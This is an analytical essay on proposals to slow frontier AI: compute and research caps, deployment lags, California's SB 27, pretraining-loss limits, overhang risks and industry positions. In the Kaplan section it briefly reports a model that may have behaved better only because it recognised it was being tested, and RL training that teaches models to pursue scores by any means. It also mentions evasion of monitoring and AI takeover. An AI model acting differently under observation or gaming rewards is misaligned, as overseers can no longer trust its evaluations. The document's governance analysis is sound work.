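Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, proposed much looser limits in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would cap training at 10^27 FLOP and inference at 10^20 FLOP per second. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

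His training cap is a thousand times MIRI's and twice the size of the largest known run. At fivefold growth a year, the largest runs would reach it in about five months. The cap would have allowed every existing model, which makes it far easier to accept, but it may not satisfy the premise about dependence. If Kaplan is right that a developer could stay at the frontier with runs below 10^26 FLOP, a cap ten times higher would not constrain that developer.

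The limit on speed would apply to inference, but it is high. A rate of 10^20 FLOP per second is about the peak output of 100,000 H100s, and would let a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B generate roughly 120 million tokens a second. The limit would restrict few organizations other than a company that wanted to run a huge number of AI researchers at once.

Nobody knows exactly where the danger begins, so MIRI's cap is meant to keep developers well short of it, even though this means giving up a lot of useful AI. Aguirre's cap is meant to stop the largest future systems while leaving current ones alone. It starts with no safety margin, so it would need to be lowered much sooner than MIRI's if training methods improved.

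### Limits on research compute

A cap can also limit how much research a company does, whatever the size of its training runs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to "capabilities R&D", which covers experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and running AI agents that help with either. Larsen and Dean both work at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development.

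Each company would log every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours, model and data used. It would then classify the jobs, convert chip-hours on different chips to a common unit and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. Work that improves capabilities would count as capabilities work even if it also improves safety. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company devotes 66% of its compute to capabilities. After the change, this falls to 20%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51% and the share for other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. The company can therefore earn money from the chips it moves out of capabilities work, which it could not do if it were banned from using them.

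Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very fast progress once AI systems do most AI research) by a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to agree on something more durable, such as MIRI's treaty.

Any such estimate depends on assumptions about how much compute research uses now, how strongly progress depends on it, and how far away the explosion would be without a cap. A cut from 66% to 15% reduces research compute 4.4-fold. If the explosion would otherwise be one year away and the speed of research is proportional to compute, that year of progress takes 4.4 years, a delay of 3.4 years. If speed varies with the square root of compute, the delay is 1.1 years, and if it varies with the fourth root, a little over five months. A one-year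 delay is plausible, but the estimate depends heavily on how research speed varies with compute, which nobody has measured well.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that AI progress depends strongly on compute. It measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and in its forecasting model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. The paper found a consistent relationship between task length and training compute within two families of open models, which supports part of the forecasting model. However, this evidence comes from training runs and gives little indication of how much researchers could achieve with fewer experiments.

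*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* presents another model, in which the rate of software improvement equals research effort divided by a difficulty term that rises as the easier ideas run out. It assumes that a project with less compute never has to retrain an AI model from scratch, so a real tenfold cut in compute would probably slow progress somewhat more than estimated.

A cap on a *share* of compute also loosens as companies buy more chips. If a company's total compute triples every year, 15% of its compute will equal the original 66% after about 16 months. If progress depends on all the research compute used so far, the delay will approach 16 months but never exceed it. A limit on the absolute amount of research compute would avoid this. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap above a certain total of research compute as the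 first of several layers of restrictions.

A research cap covers every stage of development, so developers can compensate only with more people or with ideas that need little compute. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little compute as negligible, which keeps the rules simple but leaves those ideas unrestricted.

The hardest part of enforcing a cap is checking companies' figures. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on the inputs to AI research needs such disclosures, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. On the website for their plan, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that basic logging would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think that with extra measures auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat.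 If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company under a 15% cap could secretly use 21%, or 40% more than its allowance, which would weaken the cap but not make it useless.

An alternative is a deployment lag, which would let a company train a new model but make it wait before using it for AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggest a wait of perhaps nine months. The lag would also delay when AI systems could sabotage the research they are helping with. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate research caps as about as good as lags or slightly better, and would prefer to have both. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag does little until AI systems are doing a large part of the work.

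California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, now contains both. State senator Josh Becker introduced the bill in December 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that it would apply from April 2027 to developers that spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The compute threshold only identifies who has to obey the rules, so the bill does not depend on models becoming dangerous at 10^25 FLOP.

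### A limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki's essay of 22 November 2026 proposed limiting the results of training instead of the inputs. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and to cross each limit only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal in full.

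Pretraining loss is a useful basis for a limit because it summarises broad ability in one number, does not reach a maximum as benchmark scores do, and can be measured before RL begins. It might also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's best internal model had already reached a loss of 0.732 in November. At the recent rate of 0.156 a year, the next models would take two and a half to four months to reach 0.68 to 0.7, the range where OpenAI expects further abilities.

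A loss limit also stays equally strict as pretraining methods improve, whereas a compute cap lets developers use better methods to train better models. Under a loss limit, better methods reduce the compute needed to train the same model, so more developers become able to reach the limit.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He agrees that AI should not improve itself without human oversight and considers loss an excellent research tool, but he has three objections to using it as a limit. One is that loss misses what RL adds, as the nearly equal losses of GPT-4o and o3 show. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports his view that a low loss guarantees a certain level of capability but a high loss does not rule it out. The premise about substitutes fails here because RL can substitute for a lower loss.

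He also thinks developers could easily raise their measured loss without weakening the finished product, by changing the last part of pretraining or what the model learns to predict. Customers never see a model's pretraining loss, so a higher figure does the company almost no harm. A company could lower its score on a test of the finished model only by selling a worse product or lying.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with much more RL, which he thinks is more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of RL tasks. If even one of them rewards the wrong behaviour, intensive training can teach a model to pursue high scores by any means. He offers some evidence from four Claude models that were post-trained at about the same time. In automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, the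 smallest model scored 3.19 and the others 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, with stronger pretrained models scoring better.

This is weak evidence, as Kaplan admits. The best-scoring model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only for the test. The comparison also does not vary the amount of RL. A more useful experiment would compare the behaviour of two equally capable models, one made with more pretraining and the other with more RL.

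Stronger pretraining carries its own risk because it lets models do more reasoning without writing it down. Pachocki expects current methods of checking models to deteriorate further as pretraining loss falls. Kaplan acknowledges the problem but thinks the AI systems that monitor other models will improve too. Neither company has shown that its preferred approach is safer.

A common limit on loss would also have to correct for differences in how models split text into tokens, as Davidmanheim points out, because Anthropic's models use more tokens per word. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80 per token, and another splits it into 400 tokens with an average loss of 0.50. Both have a total loss of 200, so they predict the passage equally well, but the second appears closer to the limit. Measuring loss per character would fix this, provided both companies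 used the same text.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could prepare such a text fairly easily. They worry more that companies would game the measurement. In their deliberately silly example, a company trains a model never to produce the letter Z. The model would be almost as useful as before, but its loss on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would notice that, but subtler changes might be hard to distinguish from honest research. The auditors would have to read the company's code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to see what it could really do.

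They also find it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build smarter systems despite the limit. They still favour Pachocki's proposal because it would slow progress somewhat and create a standard that companies could tighten later. They would like it much more if it also limited research on pretraining methods.

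Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and combine it with a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This covers more of the substitutes than loss alone does, but it is harder to turn into a rule because companies would have to agree on several limits instead of one.

### What happens when a limit ends

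A limit can leave developers with unused chips, methods or models that they could put to use quickly once the limit ends. This unused potential is called an overhang.

Suppose that the compute available for the largest training run grows fivefold a year and better methods make each operation three times as effective each year. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. Governments cap training runs at their current size for two years, while companies keep buying chips and improving their methods. Over those two years, effective compute grows ninefold from better methods alone, instead of 225-fold. When the cap ends, developers have 25 times as much hardware as they were allowed to use, and their next large run can make up the whole difference. If that run takes three months, effective compute rises 25-fold in that time, an increase that would normally take 14 months.

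If a dangerous capability needs 100 times the original effective compute, it would arrive after about 20 months without the cap. The cap delays it by seven months, to around 27 months, when developers do their first large run after the cap ends. But developers then go from nine times the original effective compute to 100 times in a single run, whereas without the cap that increase would have taken nearly 11 months and researchers could have studied the models in between.

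This is the main argument that caps can do harm. Laws, security and safety research may adapt better to steady progress than to a jump. The overhang also makes a cap harder to maintain, because the reward for breaking it grows every month. In the example, a company that broke the cap after two years could train with 25 times as much compute as rivals that obeyed it. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman also warns that a rival country could steal the unused methods, which would probably end the slowdown suddenly.

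The type of overhang depends on the limit. A loss limit leaves both methods and chips unused, while a deployment lag leaves finished models that researchers are not yet allowed to use. Under a research cap, the chips serve customers, but a company could move them back to research very quickly.

Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. Governments might also never lift the limit, or might lift it gradually. If, in the example, they raised the cap fivefold a year instead of removing it, effective compute would return to its old growth rate of 15-fold a year. The 14-month delay would then be permanent, and there would be no jump.

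Progress may not catch up fully even if a cap ends suddenly. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that impressive models attract researchers, who speed up progress, so a pause removes one source of progress. If chip supply and the efficiency of methods each only doubled every year under the cap, effective compute would be 16 times its original level when the cap ended, rather than 225 times, and developers would still be almost a year behind where they would have been without it.

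The strength of this objection depends largely on how people would use the extra time. Passing laws and securing data centres take months regardless of which models exist. Research on how to control a dangerous model may need access to a model nearly as capable, and for that work the months just before a dangerous model is built are the most valuable. A cap that ends abruptly allows more time for laws and security but less for this research. The objection therefore seems strong against a short pause with a fixed end date, and much weaker against a limit that governments relax in steps.

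### Where governments and companies stand

By late 2026, slowing AI development had unusual support from the industry, though mostly under the name of "pacing". Over 1,000 people signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow development jointly, according to KIberblick's German news report *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and use the time for security and alignment research. He also suggested that companies wait a set number of days before using a new model for AI research.

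In an essay the same day, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they had paused training and evaluation of their most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that the essay names no outside body to verify the pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supports common limits and links them to a White House accord in which developers agreed to set safety standards, according to Mowshowitz.

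These steps are small compared with the rate of progress. At the recent pace of about 16 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, six weeks of progress amounts to roughly two points. The steps are also voluntary, so the premise about exclusion holds only for companies that choose to take part. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody has settled what pacing means, which lets supporters claim benefits that no particular mechanism would deliver. He expects governments to attempt pacing anyway, and fears that they will adopt a badly designed version if no better one is ready.

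The US government has not agreed to any limit. In September 2026, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown. However, the United States and China announced talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents that month, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and President Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that AI should remain "always under human control". A treaty like MIRI's would require both countries to give up their most advanced training runs and let inspectors into their data centres.
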